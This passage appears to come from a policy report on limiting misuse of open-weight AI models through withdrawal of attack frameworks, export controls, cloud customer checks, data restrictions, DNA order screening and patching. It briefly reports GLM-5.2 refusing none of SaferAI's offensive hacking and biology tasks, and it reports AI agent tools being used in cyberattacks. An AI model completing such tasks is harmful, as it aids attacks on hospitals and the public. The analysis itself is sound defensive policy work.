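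*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter Nvidia organised in the same month, concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but opposes prohibition. Its main security argument is that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. It adds that closed models can also fail or be breached, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The signatories include Hugging Face, Microsoft and Mozilla, as well as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which later investigated the autumn attacks. Masnick (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, and that Anthropic did not sign.

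The defensive argument isn't wrong just because many signatories profit from open models and Nvidia sells the chips that run them. The letter's call for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" is a harder problem. NTIA warned in 2024 that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after a model with the dangerous ability had been released, when it would be too late to withhold an open model. The letter makes a good case against a blanket ban but offers no way to recognise a model that should stay closed.

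Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit, takes a stricter view and argues that developers "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks SaferAI set it, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, replies that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

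Both are right about some defenders. Hugging Face employs engineers who could set up a large model and use it during an attack, while most hospitals have nobody who could. Publishing a model gives both the same right to use it, but the hospital would need someone else, such as its software supplier or a security company, to use it to protect the hospital's systems.

### Withdrawing and restricting attack software

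The developer of an agent framework can take it down, as ARTEX's developer did, and so can the site that hosts the code. ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, bought CyberStrikeAI in late September 2026 and discontinued the open-source version in November after attackers abused it. By then, other users had made more than 1,300 copies on GitHub, and some remained available after the removal, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). Removing nearly all of the copies would not keep the tool from attackers, because an attacker needs only one.

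A withdrawal still has some effect. The developer stops providing updates, and ThreatBook warned that copies elsewhere might be unsafe, which could put off people who can't check the code. But those who can check it lose little, and they have alternatives. In late November, the Italian and Swiss cybersecurity agencies warned about attacks with at least five agent tools, including CyberStrikeAI. Much of the harm from a withdrawal falls on authorised testers, who used the same software to find weaknesses before attackers did.

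Governments have tried to restrict attack software before, through the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among about forty countries to coordinate export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. In December 2013, after reports that companies had sold spyware to repressive governments, its members added controls aimed at "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences to extract data or take control. The controls covered the tools for creating, delivering and operating such software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself, so that people who merely had it on their devices would not be punished.

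Security researchers objected that the definitions also covered their work. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes an exploit to prove it and sends it to the software's maker, who may be in another country. Penetration-testing products do much the same things as spyware. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the controls in 2015, it received hundreds of comments, most of them critical, and went back to renegotiate. That year, Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal difficulty of moving exploits across borders. In 2017 the members exempted the disclosure of flaws and the response to attacks, and American rules took effect in 2022.

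These controls would have done almost nothing about CyberStrikeAI. Wassenaar's software controls exempt programs that anyone can freely obtain, and China, where ThreatBook is based, isn't a member. Removing the exemption would put thousands of volunteer programmers under export law, while attackers could keep using the copies they already had. The controls make more sense for a company that sells spyware to governments, because it knows who its customers are and has a product to protect and a licence it could lose.

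Integrations are easier to restrict than frameworks, with little disruption to legitimate users. But cancelling a key or requiring a second proof of identity protects only one account at a time, so it works best for the accounts attackers most want to reach.

### Checks on computing customers

Cloud companies and firms that host open models can ask who their customers are and watch for signs of abuse. AISI includes such "know your customer" checks among its strategies for open-weight models. A hosting company can also screen requests with a classifier, such as Shieldstral, which Mistral recently released with open weights.

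Governments could make these checks compulsory. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting duty covered training, so it would not have applied to customers who rented machines only to run a downloaded model. Legal authority is another difficulty. Mayer Brown notes that the department long held that using software remotely is not an export, and that a bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give it power over such use. In its letter to Anthropic, the department seemed to assume it already had this power.

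Checks can't reach private hardware, so they would be most effective with the largest models, which few people could afford to run themselves. The processors for a private copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro would cost about $576,000. Checks would still miss criminals who run smaller models at home and spy agencies that can afford the machines.

Criminals can also use a false identity, hijack an approved customer's account or find a less careful host abroad. Even if Vapor Panda had lost its DeepSeek accounts and had to pay another host ten times as much, the planning agents' tokens for 200 attacks would have cost only about $33,000. Closing the accounts would still have interrupted the attacks and left investigators with records of the accounts' users.

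Some checks burden legitimate users more than others. Confirming a customer's identity is a modest burden for a company, but it may exclude students and people in countries with poor identity documents. Reading prompts is much more intrusive. NTIA observes that healthcare and financial firms value open models partly because they can process confidential records without sharing them. Scanning every request would remove that advantage, so a host might scan only requests from customers who showed other signs of abuse.

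### Restricting biological data

Developers can leave dangerous biological data out of a model's training, but people can add it back if they can get it. Funding bodies and database owners could make that harder by restricting access to the small set of data that is especially sensitive. Researchers in human genetics already often have to apply to a committee before they can use patient data.

Restricting data would mainly affect people who want to fine-tune an open model such as Evo 2. It can't do much about data that is already public, but it is more promising for new data. A laboratory that produces unusually sensitive measurements can decide how to share them before anyone else has a copy, just as a developer can with weights.

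Scientists who develop vaccines or track outbreaks need some of the same data, sometimes urgently. A slow committee could delay them, and researchers in poorer countries might find it harder to qualify for access. The restricted category therefore has to be narrow. Countries also need to agree on it, since a single public database abroad would defeat the restriction.

For hacking, restricting data looks much less attractive. Defenders rely on public descriptions of flaws to know what to repair, and Moonshot's filter had only a modest effect on K3.1 Pro's hacking ability.

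### Screening DNA orders

Many laboratories order DNA from specialised companies. In synthesis screening, the company compares each order with known dangerous sequences and checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. If something looks wrong, trained staff investigate and can refuse the order or alert the authorities. Screening happens when the customer tries to obtain materials, so it works whether their plan came from an open model, a closed one or a textbook.

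Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium already screen orders voluntarily, and the consortium estimates that they have about 80% of the world's commercial capacity. In 2024, the US government adopted a framework under which federally funded researchers were to buy only from companies that screen. An executive order in May 2025 called for a revised version with stronger enforcement. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require screening by law.

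A determined buyer would look for one of the companies that don't screen orders. A laboratory with its own synthesis machine may also avoid screening, unless the machine's maker builds in a similar check. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft reported that screening software failed to recognise some proteins that AI had redesigned. Its developers then updated it to catch most of them, without having to recall anything already in circulation.

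Screening places a relatively small burden on legitimate customers. Most orders are harmless and pass quickly, though people who study dangerous organisms have to provide more paperwork and wait longer. Companies that screen have to pay for software and expert staff, so a firm that skips screening can charge less. A legal requirement to screen would remove that advantage within a country. Requiring buyers to use firms that screen can extend the effect abroad, since universities would stop ordering from firms that don't comply.

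Screening does not stop someone who gets dangerous material another way, such as by taking it from the laboratory where they work. Laboratories have to prevent this themselves through security and supervision.

### Protecting the targets

Software makers and the organisations that use their products can fix the weaknesses that attackers exploit. Unlike the other controls, this works equally well whether the attacker has an open model, a stolen account or no AI at all. This is why the British cybersecurity agency could judge that ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all the autumn attacks it saw.

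In the Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 needed at least 12 hours to turn a published fix into an attack. If Mozilla delivered each fix within that time, even the fastest attack would come too late to use against people whose browsers had updated. Mozilla could also keep the code for a security fix private until the update was ready, though outside programmers would then have less chance to review it.

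Installing updates quickly can be dangerous. In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. Testing updates takes time, and hospitals are especially wary of changing software that runs medical equipment. Much old equipment no longer gets updates at all. Organisations that can't update quickly, or at all, may have to isolate vulnerable machines from the rest of the network and keep backups that an intruder can't reach.

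Defenders will also need help handling the number of flaws that models now find. The White House set up a clearinghouse with private companies in July 2026 to deal with software vulnerabilities, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Z.ai's free scans could help volunteers who maintain widely used code. But someone still has to write, test and install the repairs. If the money goes only to finding flaws, maintainers could have more repairs to make without more people to make them.

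Equivalent defenses in biology include disease surveillance, better ventilation, protective equipment and faster vaccine development. They would also help against natural outbreaks, so they are worth having even if nobody misuses a model. But they take years to build and can't remove a weakness the way a software patch can.

### Why hacking and biology need different controls

Attackers can usually get each thing they need for hacking from several sources. Suppose each hosting company refuses a criminal 90% of the time, and the decisions are independent. A criminal who applies to ten companies still has a 65% chance that at least one will accept. Agent frameworks are even harder to withhold, since people can download them without applying to anyone. Controls on either layer work well only if almost every supplier takes part.

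In biology, someone may have to get past several controls in turn. If a project required three purchases, and each supplier had an independent 50% chance of recognising the danger, only one buyer in eight would get through all three. A refusal can also lead to a police investigation, so trying again is riskier than applying to another host. Imperfect checks can therefore add up to strong protection, but only if the project needs all three purchases and the buyer can't go to a supplier who doesn't check.

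This makes physical supplies the most promising place to control biological misuse, supplemented by narrow limits on data. For hacking, the most promising place to apply controls after a release is at the target, with support from hosts that cut off obvious abuse. Before a release, the weights matter more for hacking than for biology, because many potential attackers already have the other inputs or can get them cheaply.

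Screening orders is less likely to stop people who already have legitimate access to a well-equipped laboratory. They may not need to order anything suspicious, and their suppliers have good reason to trust them. For these few people, a model's advice may be one of the last things they lack, so keeping the most dangerous biological knowledge out of open weights could protect against them where screening would not.
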